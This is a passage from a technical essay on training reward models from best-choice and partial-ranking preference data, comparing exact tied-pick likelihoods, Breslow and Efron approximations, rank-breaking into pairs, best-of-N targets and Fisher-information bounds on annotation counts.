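P = integral from u = 0 to 1 of the product over picked i of (1 − u^(w_i / W_U))

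For A and B it is the integral of (1 − u²)(1 − u), which is again 0.417. A computer can approximate the integral by dividing the range into small intervals. For a fixed error, the time to compute the likelihood and its gradient grows with the cube of the group size instead of its factorial.

Ma and colleagues also cover records with several groups, such as those of the second manager. The likelihood is a product with one factor for each group except the last. Each factor is the probability that everything in the group beats everything in the groups below. If an annotator calls A best, B and C acceptable and D bad, the first factor is the probability that A beats the other three, which is 1/2. The second is the probability that B and C both beat D, which is 2/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 0.417. The product is 0.208.

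### Breslow's and Efron's approximations

Cox regression programs often avoid the exact calculation by using one of two approximations from the 1970s. Norman Breslow's approximation keeps all the tied items in the risk set for every tied event. For A and B, this gives 4/8 × 2/8 = 0.125. Bradley Efron's approximation removes part of their weight instead. Stata's *stcox* manual explains that when two events are tied, either item might have gone first, so each is still in the second risk set with probability 1/2. The second denominator is therefore 8 − (4 + 2)/2 = 5, which gives 4/8 × 2/5 = 0.20.

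Both formulas approximate the average over the possible orders, while the exact likelihood is the sum. Multiplying them by the number of orders, 2! = 2, makes them comparable. The factor is constant and makes no difference to training, but the gradients of the three methods do differ:

| Method | Probability of {A, B} | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for C and for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
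| Exact | 0.417 | −0.23 | −0.45 | +0.34 |
| Efron | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.55 | +0.33 |
| Breslow | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.25 |

Breslow's method leaves A's score unchanged, even though the annotator marked A as one of the best two. The formula treats A as available for both picks, with a 1/2 chance each time, so the expected number of picks of A is one, the same as the observed number.

This bias persists with more data. With unlimited annotations of the best two of these four responses, a model trained with Breslow's formula would converge to weights in the proportions 2.6, 1.8, 1 and 1 instead of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The reward difference between A and C would be 0.96 instead of 1.39.

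Allison and Christakis found the same kind of shrinkage in their survey of physicians. The questionnaire asked them to rank eight treatments but allowed equal ranks, and 203 of the 413 physicians in the analysis used them. The estimates for the eight treatments had a standard deviation of 0.76 with the exact method and 0.60 with Breslow's. Breslow's method also reversed the order of two pairs of neighbouring treatments, though the exact analysis had found no significant difference within either pair. Efron's results were about midway between the other two. The exact calculation took 60 seconds on their mainframe, compared with 5 for Breslow's.

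In medical data the problem is often too small to notice, because two deaths on the same day among a thousand patients hardly change the denominator. McCullagh and Nelder write that any reasonable treatment of ties should be satisfactory if the items that fail together are a small fraction of the risk set. But an annotator who marks two responses out of four has picked half the risk set, and O'Reilly's *Tied Data* warns that Breslow's approximation can be quite poor when data are heavily tied.

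Efron's method is more accurate. It is exact when the tied items have equal weights, because removing half of each then has the same effect as removing either one. Its error depends on how much the tied items differ, so it would be least accurate when one of the "good" responses is far better than the other.

Ma and colleagues compared their integral with a lower bound on the likelihood that is Breslow's formula multiplied by the number of orders. In simulations with few items, the bound recovered the true scores less accurately than methods that split the data into pairs. They also trained small neural networks to choose relevant labels for documents, treating each document's correct labels as an unordered top group. These are the percentages of each network's five highest-scored labels that were correct, on two of their datasets:

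| Dataset | Average correct labels per document | Integral | Pairs (RankNet) | Breslow-type bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki10-31K | 18.6 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 44.9 |
| Eurlex-4K | 5.3 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 41.4 |

The bound was the worst of the three on both datasets. Pairs did slightly better than the integral where the groups were small, which is closer to preference data. However, these were label-tagging tasks with thousands of candidates, so the results are weak evidence of how large the differences would be for a reward model.

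There is little reason to approximate when choice sets have four to nine items. Stata's ranking program uses the exact method by default because people in ranking studies seldom rank more than about 20 items and tied groups are small.

The ordinary Cox regression programs in the statistics packages Stata and SAS use Breslow's method by default. R's coxph function defaults to Efron's, which Mayo Clinic documentation describes as more accurate.

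The word "exact" also means different things in different software. In SAS's *The PHREG Procedure*, the exact likelihood is an integral equivalent to the sum over orders. In coxph, the "exact" option fits a different model, in which time moves in steps and two events can happen at the same instant. This model divides the product of A's and B's weights by the sum of the products for all six possible pairs, which gives 8/21, or 0.38. Allison and Christakis set it aside because it doesn't follow from the random utility model.

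### Unpicked responses are censored, not tied

Unpicked responses have no recorded order either, and Allison and Christakis recommend entering them as a group tied for last place. If the last rank a person gives is 3, all the unranked items get rank 4, and the analyst doesn't need to mark them as censored. This is correct under the exact method, because the factor the tied group adds is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible orders, which is 1.

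They add that the approach works with any partial likelihood program. That is too broad, because most of the programs available to them used Breslow's approximation, under which the extra factor is not 1. Suppose that the annotation is "A is best" and the analyst enters B, C and D as tied events. Breslow's formula multiplies the correct probability by

2/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32

This factor depends on how the weight is divided among B, C and D, and it is largest, at 1/27, when all three weights are equal. Training can therefore reduce the loss by pulling the scores of the unpicked responses together, although the annotation contains no evidence that they are similar. The effect on the gradient is large:

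| Response | Coded as censored | Coded as tied for last (Breslow) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| C | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| D | +0.125 | −0.125 |

With the wrong coding, the scores of C and D rise even though they lost, and B's score falls three times as fast as it should. If annotators kept choosing the best of these four responses, the fitted weights would converge to the proportions 1.6, 1.1, 1 and 1. The fitted reward difference between A and C would be 0.48, about a third of the true 1.39.

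Switching to Efron's method doesn't help. In the last group, every item in the risk set is tied, so Efron's three denominators are the group's total weight, two thirds of it, and one third of it. These differ from Breslow's denominators only by constant factors, so the gradient is the same.

The two descriptions of unranked items have confused users of standard software. *cmrologit and ties*, a question on a Stata forum, points out that one manual distinguishes unranked alternatives from ties, while another says that leaving them unranked is equivalent to tying them for the lowest rank. Albagli's proof shows that the two are equivalent under the exact method, because the tied group's factor is always 1. Marking the items as incomplete gives the same estimates without computing that factor.

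The two codings give different results under the approximations. Stata's ranking program switches from the exact method to Efron's when the user requests standard errors that allow for several judgements by one person, and annotators usually make several. If the analyst has entered unranked items as an ordinary last-place tie, the switch changes the estimates as well as the standard errors.

The safe coding for Cox software gives each response a time and a marker that shows whether it was picked:

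| Response | A is best | A, then B | A and B, unordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | time 1, picked | time 1, picked | time 1, picked |
| B | time 2, censored | time 2, picked | time 1, picked |
| C | time 2, censored | time 3, censored | time 2, censored |
| D | time 2, censored | time 3, censored | time 2, censored |

In a neural reward model, the mask in step 5 serves as the censoring marker. Changing the weights of C and D from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5 tests for both a missing mask and a spurious tie. The correct loss depends on the unpicked responses only through their total weight, so the loss for "A, then B" should stay at 1.39. If it changes, the program is using an order or a tie that the annotator never gave.

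## Turning a top choice into pairs

Most preference-training code takes pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A developer whose annotators recorded only "A is best" can switch to the softmax loss, or turn each choice into pairs and keep the Bradley-Terry loss. Some conversions recover the right reward differences, but others give wrong ones no matter how much data is used.

We can tell the conversions apart by checking the odds. In the running example A has weight 4 and C has weight 1, so in pairs of A and C, A should be chosen four times as often as C. The Bradley-Terry loss fits the logarithm of these odds. If the odds are 4, the fitted reward difference is the true one, 1.39. If the conversion has changed the odds, the fitted difference is wrong. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), prove that the estimates are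 consistent, meaning that they converge to the true values as the data grow, if and only if the conversion matches the true odds for every pair of items.

### The winner and one random unchosen response

Suppose the program pairs the winner with one of the three unchosen responses, each equally likely. To get a pair with A chosen and C rejected, A must win and the program must then draw C, which has probability 4/8 × 1/3 = 1/6. The reverse pair has probability 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24, so among pairs of A and C, the odds that A is the chosen response are exactly 4 to 1.

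The same holds for any choice set. With K responses of total weight W, the odds of i over j are

[w_i/W × 1/(K − 1)] / [w_j/W × 1/(K − 1)] = w_i / w_j

The other responses affect only W, which cancels. The pairs therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, even if a developer mixes choice sets of different sizes.

This depends on a fair draw. Let q(j | i) be the probability that the program draws j after i has won. The odds that i rather than j is the winner in a pair are then w_i q(j | i) / (w_j q(i | j)), and the q terms cancel only if they are equal. Suppose a developer wants "hard negatives", rejected responses that are nearly as good as the winner, and draws each unchosen response with probability proportional to its weight. The program draws C after a win for A with probability 1/4, but draws A after a win for C with probability 4/7, so the odds for A over C fall from 4 to 1.75.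 A developer who knows the drawing probabilities can correct the error by adding log q(j | i) − log q(i | j) to the reward difference inside the loss.

### Nested case-control studies

Epidemiologists have used the same device since the 1970s. The Cox partial likelihood needs the characteristics of everyone in the risk set at every death, and in a large cohort that might mean thousands of laboratory tests. A nested case-control study measures only the person who died, called the case, and a few controls drawn at random from the others still at risk at that moment. In 1977 Thomas suggested keeping the partial likelihood but putting only these people in the denominator. With one control, the formula is

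w_case / (w_case + w_control)

This is the Bradley-Terry probability, with the winner as the case and the random unchosen response as the control.

*Asymptotic Theory for Nested Case-Control Sampling in the Cox Regression Model* (Goldstein and Langholz, 1992) gives the large-sample theory, including consistency and the precision lost relative to measuring the full cohort. *Methods for the analysis of sampled cohort data* (Borgan, Goldstein and Langholz, 1995) extends the theory to other sampling rules whose probabilities are fixed before each event. The correction for hard negatives is an example of this approach. Chen later found an estimator that needs no more data than Thomas's and has a smaller variance whenever the characteristics affect the hazard.

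The method also allows more than one control. If the program keeps A with B and C, the softmax over those three gives A a probability of 4/7, and training on these smaller sets still recovers the true reward differences. This could help when nine long responses don't fit in memory. However, epidemiologists leave people out because measuring them is expensive, while a reward-model developer already has every response and saves only computation by dropping some.

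### The winner and every unchosen response

Instead of drawing one rejected response, the program can pair the top choice with all of them, turning "A is best" into A over B, A over C and A over D. The pair A over C then appears whenever A wins, and C over A appears whenever C wins, so the odds are again (4/8)/(1/8) = 4. The average of the three losses equals the expected loss of one randomly drawn pair, so redrawing the rejected response on every pass through the data approximates using all three pairs.

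All three pairs come from one win by A, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying their Bradley-Terry probabilities gives 2/3 × 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.43, while the probability that A is best is 0.50. Statisticians call such a product a composite likelihood. Maximizing it can still give the right parameter values, even though it is not the probability of anything the annotator did. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (2023) describes the same trade-off for full rankings, where splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the pairwise probabilities correct but loses the dependence between them.

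Ordinary standard errors are too small because they treat pairs from the same choice as independent. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, give the correct large-sample variance. It is called a sandwich formula because it puts the actual variance of the gradient between two copies of the inverse curvature of the loss. For K equally good responses, the correct variance of a fitted reward difference is K/2 times the ordinary estimate. The true standard error is therefore 1.4 times the reported one with four responses and 2.1 times with nine. When a full ranking of nine is split into 36 pairs, it is 1.8 times the reported one.

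The fix is to treat each annotation as one unit, either by computing the variance from each annotation's total gradient or by resampling whole annotations. Few developers report standard errors for a reward model's parameters, but the same problem affects error bars on test accuracy, because 36 test pairs from one ranking provide much less information than 36 pairs from different prompts.

### Best against worst, and other distortions

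Another common conversion pairs the best response with the worst, which requires the annotator to mark both. With only A, B and C, whose weights are 4, 2 and 1, A is best and C is worst only in the order A, B, C, which has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. The reverse order, C, B, A, has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 1/21. The odds that A beats C in these pairs are therefore 8 instead of 4, the ratio of their weights, and the learned reward difference is 2.08 instead of 1.39.

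The gap looks larger because C has to do more than beat A to appear as the chosen response. It must also beat B, and A must lose to B. Under this conversion, the odds of A over C are

(w_A / w_C) × (w_A + w_B) / (w_B + w_C)

so they depend on B. They approach 16 if B is very bad and 4 if B is very good. No single reward difference between A and C can fit both cases, and the distortion grows with the size of the set. With D added, the odds are about 15.9.

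Other selections understate the gap. These are the odds of A over C for several ways of extracting pairs from rankings of A, B and C:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Odds of A over C (true value 4) |
|---|---|
| Winner and one random other | 4 |
| Winner and each of the others | 4 |
| All pairs | 4 |
| Second place and last place | 4 |
| Winner and runner-up | 2 |
| Neighbouring places only | 2.75 |
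| Best and worst | 8 |

Keeping only the winner and runner-up, which look like the most informative pair, amounts to the hard-negative sampling described above, because better responses are more likely to come second.

### Which pairs are safe to keep

Researchers call splitting rankings into pairs rank-breaking. The consistent ways of doing it are built from position-k breakings, which pair the item in position k with every item below it. Suppose the annotator has made k − 1 picks and i and j are both still available. The odds that the next pick is i rather than j are w_i / w_j, whatever the earlier picks were. If either is picked, the other must rank below it, so keeping all the lower positions introduces no selection. If only some are kept, such as the runner-up or the last place, whether the pair appears depends on later picks.

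Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, prove the converse, that under Plackett-Luce a selection of positions is consistent only if it is a union of position-k breakings. Their estimator matches observed and expected frequencies. Zhao and Xia prove the same result for the Bradley-Terry loss, and show that weights can differ between positions as long as all the pairs from one position have the same weight. The second and last places work in the table because they are the complete position-2 breaking of a three-item ranking.

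The rule depends on the noise distribution. The 2014 paper also shows that with normally distributed noise, keeping all the pairs is the only consistent choice. If the earlier worst-first model were true, the rule would reverse, and a safe selection would pair the item in a given position with every item above it instead of every item below it. Under that model, pairing the winner with a random unchosen response would give odds of about 6.7 for A over C in the four-response example. Pairing first place with last, however, fails for three or more items under any noise distribution that covers the whole number line.

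Using all the pairs from a full ranking is therefore the most robust choice. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) uses these pairs to recover the order of items without knowing the noise distribution, and shows that the task is intrinsically harder when only winners are recorded.

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, apply the theory to incomplete rankings. They define a separator as an item that has at least one item below it and whose order relative to every other item is known. A consistent conversion pairs each separator with every item below it and makes no other pairs. With four items, "A is best" has one separator, A, and gives three pairs. "A, then B" has two separators, A and B, and gives five pairs.

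If an annotator marks A and B as the best two without ordering them, there is no separator. Recording A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D distorts the odds, even though all four statements are true. If annotators kept marking the best two of these four responses, the resulting pairs would give odds of 5.4 for A over C. A developer with unordered choices needs the likelihood for tied picks.

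Khetan and Oh also show that, for a set of K responses, their bound on the error is smallest when each pair from the separator in position p has weight 1/(K − p). Each of A's three pairs gets 1/3 and each of B's two pairs gets 1/2, so both picks have the same total weight. InstructGPT's developers weighted every pair in a ranking of nine equally, which gave the first pick eight times the total weight of the last. Both schemes are consistent. Khetan and Oh's guarantee assumes that the data collector fixes the shape of the record before seeing any preferences, for example by asking everyone for their top two.

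### Pairs among the unchosen responses

If an annotator records only "A is best", the record contains no evidence about the order of B, C and D. No weighting can justify pairs that compare these three with one another, because the direction of each pair would have to come from something other than the annotator's choice.

Suppose that the program uses the winner's pairs and also orders each pair of unchosen responses by coin toss, which gives the added pairs odds of 1. B and C are both unchosen in 5/8 of annotations, so the coin favours each of them in 5/16. The odds of B over C become (1/4 + 5/16) / (1/8 + 5/16) = 1.29, when they should be 2. The odds of A over C fall from 4 to 2.2. The coin-toss pairs bring the scores closer together, much as Breslow's approximation does when unranked responses are coded as ties.

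Ordering B and C by their position in the list of responses has the same effect as a missing mask. Ordering them with an existing reward model produces more plausible pairs, but the new model then learns the old model's ranking of B and C. That may be useful as a deliberate choice, but such pairs shouldn't be counted as human preference data.

### From fixed items to a reward model

Rank-breaking theory usually gives every item its own score and assumes that many people judge the same items. A reward model has to generalise, because most responses appear in only one annotation. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove results closer to this setting. Their reward is a linear function of fixed features, such as the output of a frozen language model with its last layer removed. They assume that the features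 and the true coefficients are bounded, and that annotators' complete rankings of K responses follow the Plackett-Luce model.

Under these conditions, maximising the ranking likelihood and splitting each ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs both recover the true coefficients. With d features and n rankings, the error is roughly proportional to the square root of d/n. Zhu and colleagues measure this error only along directions in which the compared responses differ, so if a feature never differs between responses to the same prompt, the data don't determine its coefficient. Their error bound for the ranking likelihood contains an extra factor that grows with K, which makes it look worse than splitting. They attribute the extra factor to a loose proof and show that the ranking likelihood is more efficient in large samples.

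These results support InstructGPT's use of pairs, but InstructGPT trained the whole network, not just a final linear layer. The theorems for K-wise data also assume complete rankings, so they don't directly cover a single best choice. Recovering the coefficients doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which always taking the action with the highest estimated reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less than the best action, for any sample size above one. They avoid this with a pessimistic method that lowers the estimated value of actions poorly covered by the data.

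### When the judge makes no mistakes

The annotator has been noisy so far, but *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses a judge who always picks the response with the highest hidden true reward. For each prompt, a program samples N candidates from a base distribution, usually a language model's outputs, and the judge picks the best. The rejected response is either another candidate chosen at random (best-vs-random) or the worst one (best-vs-worst).

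If A is truly better than C, this judge never chooses C when A is available. The odds of A over C are then infinite, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, and no finite gap minimises it. The learned gaps therefore depend on whatever limits the size of the network's scores. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that neither conversion generally has an exact Bradley-Terry form.

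Best-vs-random is the same conversion as pairing the winner with a random unchosen response, but this result differs from the first because the judge is perfect rather than noisy. Multiplying every reward by 2 squares the weights and makes a noisy annotator more reliable. The conversion still recovers the true odds of A over C, which are now 16. Multiplying the original rewards by 10 makes the odds about a million. A perfect judge is the limit as the multiplier grows, where the true odds are infinite. A noisy annotator sometimes prefers C to A, and how often this happens measures the size of the gap between them. A perfect judge never prefers C to A, so its choices contain only the order.

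To get a finite target, Pukdee and colleagues replace the rejected candidate with a fresh draw from the base distribution. A poor response can then be chosen over a good one, if all N candidates happened to be poor and the fresh draw was good. The reward that minimises the loss is

r(y) = log [P_best(y) / P_base(y)] + constant

P_base(y) is the probability of drawing y from the base distribution, and P_best(y) is the probability that y is the best of N draws. Let F(y) be the share of the base distribution at or below y in quality, and F⁻(y) the share strictly below it. Then P_best(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

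For example, suppose the base distribution contains four equally likely responses and the judge ranks them A, B, C, D. With N = 2, the learned weights are in the proportions 7, 5, 3 and 1. With N = 4, the proportions are 175, 65, 15 and 1. The reward difference between A and D grows from 1.95 to 5.16, even though the responses and the judge are the same. The order is always right, but the sizes of the gaps depend only on that order, N and the base distribution, not on how far apart the judge's true rewards are.

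The best-vs-worst target replaces P_base with the probability that y is the worst of a separate set of N draws. In the example with N = 4, this doubles the difference between A and D to 10.3.

As N grows, the practical conversions approach these targets. If no two responses are equally good, a fresh draw beats the best of N candidates with probability 1/(N + 1), which is one in five for N = 4 and one in 17 for N = 16. Best-vs-random data never include such upsets, but their absence matters less as they become rarer. For best-vs-worst, the corresponding upset is the worst of one set beating the best of another, which has probability 1/70 for N = 4. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at similar rates for a convex class of reward functions with bounded scores. The average squared difference between the learned and target gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1 for best-vs-random,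 and it shrinks exponentially with N for best-vs-worst. They leave small N as an open problem, so the theorems don't establish whether four candidates are enough.

A Bradley-Terry form does not require the chosen and rejected responses to be independent, although the paper, read literally, describes independence as exactly the condition for it. If the probability of choosing i and rejecting j is w_i times a factor that stays the same when i and j are swapped, the odds of i being chosen over j are w_i / w_j. A Plackett-Luce annotator's winner and a random unchosen response satisfy this condition, even though they come from the same choice set and so are not independent.

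Human annotators often disagree about which response is best, so they are closer to the noisy model. A fixed reward model that scores every candidate ranks them by its own scores without error, so Pukdee and colleagues' analysis covers the academic practice of keeping the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses. Best-vs-worst does not recover the true size of the gaps in either case.

### How many candidates to compare

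Pukdee and colleagues identify a trade-off in choosing N. A larger N widens the target gaps between responses, so a given estimation error is less likely to reverse their order. In the fresh-draw version, the gap between two responses y and y′ is N log(F(y)/F(y′)) plus a term that stays bounded as N grows, so the gap grows faster with N when the base distribution has more responses between the two in quality.

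But a larger N also makes the comparisons less varied. The best candidates are increasingly the same few top responses, and with best-vs-worst data nearly every pair eventually compares the very best with the very worst, which leaves few comparisons among middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues measure this coverage with a quantity they call connectivity, which can shrink exponentially with N. Their accuracy bound combines the two effects and favours a large N when there are few pairs and a small N when there are many.

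The first test of this used synthetic data, with the fresh-draw version and 20 random seeds. Larger N was better for small datasets. With 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 matched or beat larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

The second experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was the judge, and the new reward model was a linear layer on a frozen language model. Larger N again helped when there were few pairs. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the N = 2 pairs needed half as many generated responses. On large datasets, small N matched large N but never beat it, so large N did harm only in the synthetic data. Best-vs-worst did better than best-vs-random on small datasets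 and about the same on large ones. The test labels came from the same judge, so these accuracies measure how well the model recovers the judge's order, not the size of the gaps between the judge's scores.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when human labels are scarce, but they understate the annotation work this requires. A simple tournament takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons to find the best of N candidates, so finding the best of 16 takes 15. They give the number of comparisons as at most log₂ N, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds, which is four for 16 candidates. An annotator can look at several responses at once, but still has to read all 16 to produce one pair. A fair test would hold annotation time constant instead of the number of pairs.

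They also varied the base distribution, with N = 4 and best-vs-random pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy and sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Extra high-scoring responses also hurt accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the language model's answers were already mostly strong. This fits the formula for the gap. In the safety test, the model has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, and mediocre responses between the two widen the gap it has to learn.

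## How much is lost when only the top choices are recorded

Two losses that both recover the correct reward differences from unlimited data can require very different numbers of judgements to estimate those differences closely. The number depends on how much information each pick provides about the rewards.

### The information in each pick

Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, the expected curvature of the training loss at the true rewards. In large samples, the variance of a reward estimate is the inverse of the information, so sharper curvature means a more precise estimate. If p_i is the probability that the annotator picks response i, one pick gives p_i(1 − p_i) of information about i's reward when the other rewards are known.

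If m equally good responses remain, each has probability 1/m. Adding up over all m responses gives

m × (1/m) × (1 − 1/m) = (m − 1)/m

With four equally good responses, the first pick contributes 3/4 of a unit of information, the second 2/3 and the third 1/2, so a full ranking contains 1.92 units. Recording only the first pick keeps 39% of that total, and recording the first two keeps 74%. A single pair contains 1/2 of a unit, so reducing "A is best" to a comparison between A and one random loser keeps 26% of the information in the full ranking.

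The same method gives the information in other records, again for equally good responses:

| Record | Information, K = 4 | Share of full ranking, K = 4 | Share of full ranking, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and one random loser | 0.50 | 26% | 8% |
| Best response | 0.75 | 39% | 14% |
| Best two, unordered | 1.36 | 71% | 28% |
| Best two, in order | 1.42 | 74% | 29% |
| Full ranking, split into equally weighted pairs | 1.80 | 94% | 88% |
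| Full ranking | 1.92 | 100% | 100% |

When the responses are equally good, the information is spread evenly over them, so the total determines how precisely we can estimate any reward difference. If N annotators judge the same four responses, the variance of an estimated difference is 6/N divided by the figure in the second column. This is 8/N for single best choices and 3.1/N for full rankings, so we need about 2.6 times as many single choices as full rankings for the same precision.

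Splitting a full ranking into pairs loses little information by comparison. Weighting the pairs equally, as InstructGPT does, keeps 94% of the information for four responses and 88% for nine, and Khetan and Oh's weights raise both figures to 97%. Whether the annotator ranks the lower responses therefore matters much more than whether the loss uses pairs or the whole ranking.

Asking for the best two of four responses without ranking them also loses little, only three percentage points, if the training loss uses the exact likelihood for unordered picks.

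The 26% figure for a single pair applies when the program draws one loser and permanently discards the others. If it instead pairs the winner with every loser, the gradient at equal rewards is exactly K/2 times the softmax gradient. The estimate is then as precise as the softmax estimate and keeps the full 39%.

The same fractions can apply to a reward model that has to score new responses. Suppose the reward is a linear function of fixed features and the responses are independent samples with nearly equal rewards. The information in a pick is then the variance of the features among the remaining responses. For m independent samples, this variance averages (m − 1)/m times the population variance, the same factor as before.

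### Information for the annotator's time

Showing labellers four responses instead of two, as Ziegler and colleagues did, saves time only if the prompt takes long enough to read. Suppose reading the prompt takes as long as reading c responses. Choosing between two responses gives 0.5 units of information for 2 + c units of reading, and choosing the best of four gives 0.75 for 4 + c, so the choice among four is more efficient only if c is greater than 2. A long article to be summarised would easily meet this condition, but a one-line question with long answers would not.

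An annotator who has chosen the best of four responses has already read all four, so picking the second best requires no more reading. If the second pick takes no extra time, the top two give 1.42 units of information, more than pairwise comparisons give in the same reading time, even if the prompt takes no time to read.

### Responses that rarely win

Unequal rewards make single choices less informative about the weaker responses. In the running example, A, B, C and D have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, so C and D each win only an eighth of the time. With N single choices, the variance of the estimated difference between C and D is

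1/(N × 1/8) + 1/(N × 1/8) = 16/N

which is twice the value for equally good responses. A and B win more often, and the variance of the difference between them is 1/(N × 1/2) + 1/(N × 1/4) = 6/N. These are the approximate numbers of judgements needed to estimate each difference with a standard error of 0.1:

| Record | Any two of four equal responses | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 800 | 600 | 1,600 |
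| Best two, in order | 420 | 380 | 650 |
| Full ranking | 310 | 330 | 350 |

Full rankings can be used to estimate the difference between A and B about as well as the difference between C and D. Recording only the top choice keeps 56% of a full ranking's information about the difference between A and B, but only 22% of its information about the difference between C and D.

The gap widens as the weaker responses become less likely to win. Suppose A and B have weight 49 each, and C and D have weight 1 each. C and D then each win 1% of the time, so comparing them with each other takes about 50 times as many single choices as full rankings. Recording the top two helps less than before, because the first two picks are usually A and B and the third pick contains nearly all the information about how C compares with D. Top-two records would still require about 17 times as many annotations as full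 rankings.

A developer who wants to compare weak responses can also show them without the stronger ones. In this example, comparing only C and D gives about as much information about the difference between them as a full ranking of all four responses.

### Bounds on the number of judgements

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, study how many judgements any method needs when N people each rank a subset of n items. A "partial ranking" in their paper is a complete order of a subset, not a top-k list. They assume that the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that every reward lies between −b and b for some constant b.

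If everyone ranks K items, the total squared error of any unbiased estimate is, in the worst case, at least

(n − 1)² / [N × (K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K)]

The term in brackets after N is the information in a full ranking, the sum of (m − 1)/m over the picks. For a full ranking of four responses, it is 1.92, and estimating the rewards of 1,000 responses with an average squared error of 0.1 takes at least about 5,200 such rankings. If only the best of the four is recorded, the term falls to 0.75 and the minimum rises to about 13,300 choices.

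Hajek and colleagues also prove that three methods come close to the best possible: using the ranking likelihood, splitting each ranking into all its pairs, and splitting it into pairs that share no items. If each person's subset is random, it is enough in all three cases for the total number of items shown, N × K, to grow in proportion to n log n.

Such results describe how the error grows but ignore constant factors, which can matter a lot in practice. Splitting a ranking of four into two separate pairs keeps 52% of its information when the items are equally good, and for very long rankings the share falls towards 25%. Under the theorem, this method's error grows at the same rate as the ranking likelihood's, even though the method may need up to four times as much data. The guarantee for the ranking likelihood also contains a factor of e^(4b), which is about 55 when b is 1, so it isn't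 a practical estimate of the sample size.

In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) study a learner who can choose each set of K items after seeing the earlier results. They also assume the Plackett-Luce model and scale the weights so that the best item has weight 1. The learner must produce a ranking that, with probability at least 1 − δ, reverses no pair whose weights differ by ε or more.

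If only the winner of each set is recorded, the number of rounds needed is proportional to

(n / ε²) × ln(n / δ)

The set size K does not appear in this rate, so under this criterion choosing the best of a large set is essentially no better than choosing between two. If the top k are recorded in order, the number of rounds falls by a factor of k, to (n / (kε²)) × ln(n / δ). Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that reach both rates and prove matching lower bounds for algorithms that don't depend on how the items are labelled. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) reports the same k-fold reduction when the goal is only to find the best item.

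The information calculation helps explain both results. A pick from two equal items contributes 1/2 and a pick from any larger set contributes less than 1, so a larger set can at most double the information in a single choice, and the bounds leave out factors of two. Each further pick from a large set also contributes nearly 1, so the total is roughly proportional to k.

For small sets, a k-fold gain overstates the benefit of recording the top k choices. Ranking both items in a pair adds nothing to recording the winner, although a k-fold gain would double the information. With four equal items, recording the top two gives 1.9 times as much information as recording only the first, and recording the top three gives 2.6 times as much.

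Large sets can help more when most of the items are poor. *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2017) studies how to find the best k of n items by asking for the winner of sets of up to L items. In its bound, L appears only in the term n/L, the minimum number of sets needed to show every item once. This term dominates only when most items are much worse than the top k, because a good item then stands out quickly in a large set; otherwise, pairs work about as well as larger sets.

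These results assume Gumbel noise, but large sets also have limited value under other noise distributions. In *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020), the number of rounds needed to find a nearly best item is proportional to (n / (c²ε²)) × log(K / δ), which does not decrease as the set size K grows. The constant c describes how strongly a difference in utility affects the odds of winning, and depends only on the noise distribution.

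### Why two bounds for single choices disagree

Alovisetti and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about recording only winners. In their setting, an annotator sees the same K items every time. The noise is independent, has variance at most V, and comes from a log-concave distribution, such as the normal, logistic or Gumbel. The goal is a ranking that, again with probability at least 1 − δ, reverses no pair whose utilities differ by ε or more.

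In the worst case, and ignoring other logarithmic factors, the number of judgements needed is proportional to

- (V / ε²) × log(1/δ) with full rankings
- (V / (P_min × ε²)) × log(1/δ) with winners only

where P_min is the winning probability of the item that wins least often. This assumes that ε is small compared with the noise and that every item has some chance of winning. Alovisetti and colleagues give an algorithm for each case that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

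With weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, P_min is 1/8, so the formulas differ by a factor of eight. The actual ratio for comparing C and D was 4.6, because the formulas omit constants. But they still show the main problem, which is that the loss from recording only single choices grows without limit as the weakest response becomes less likely to win.

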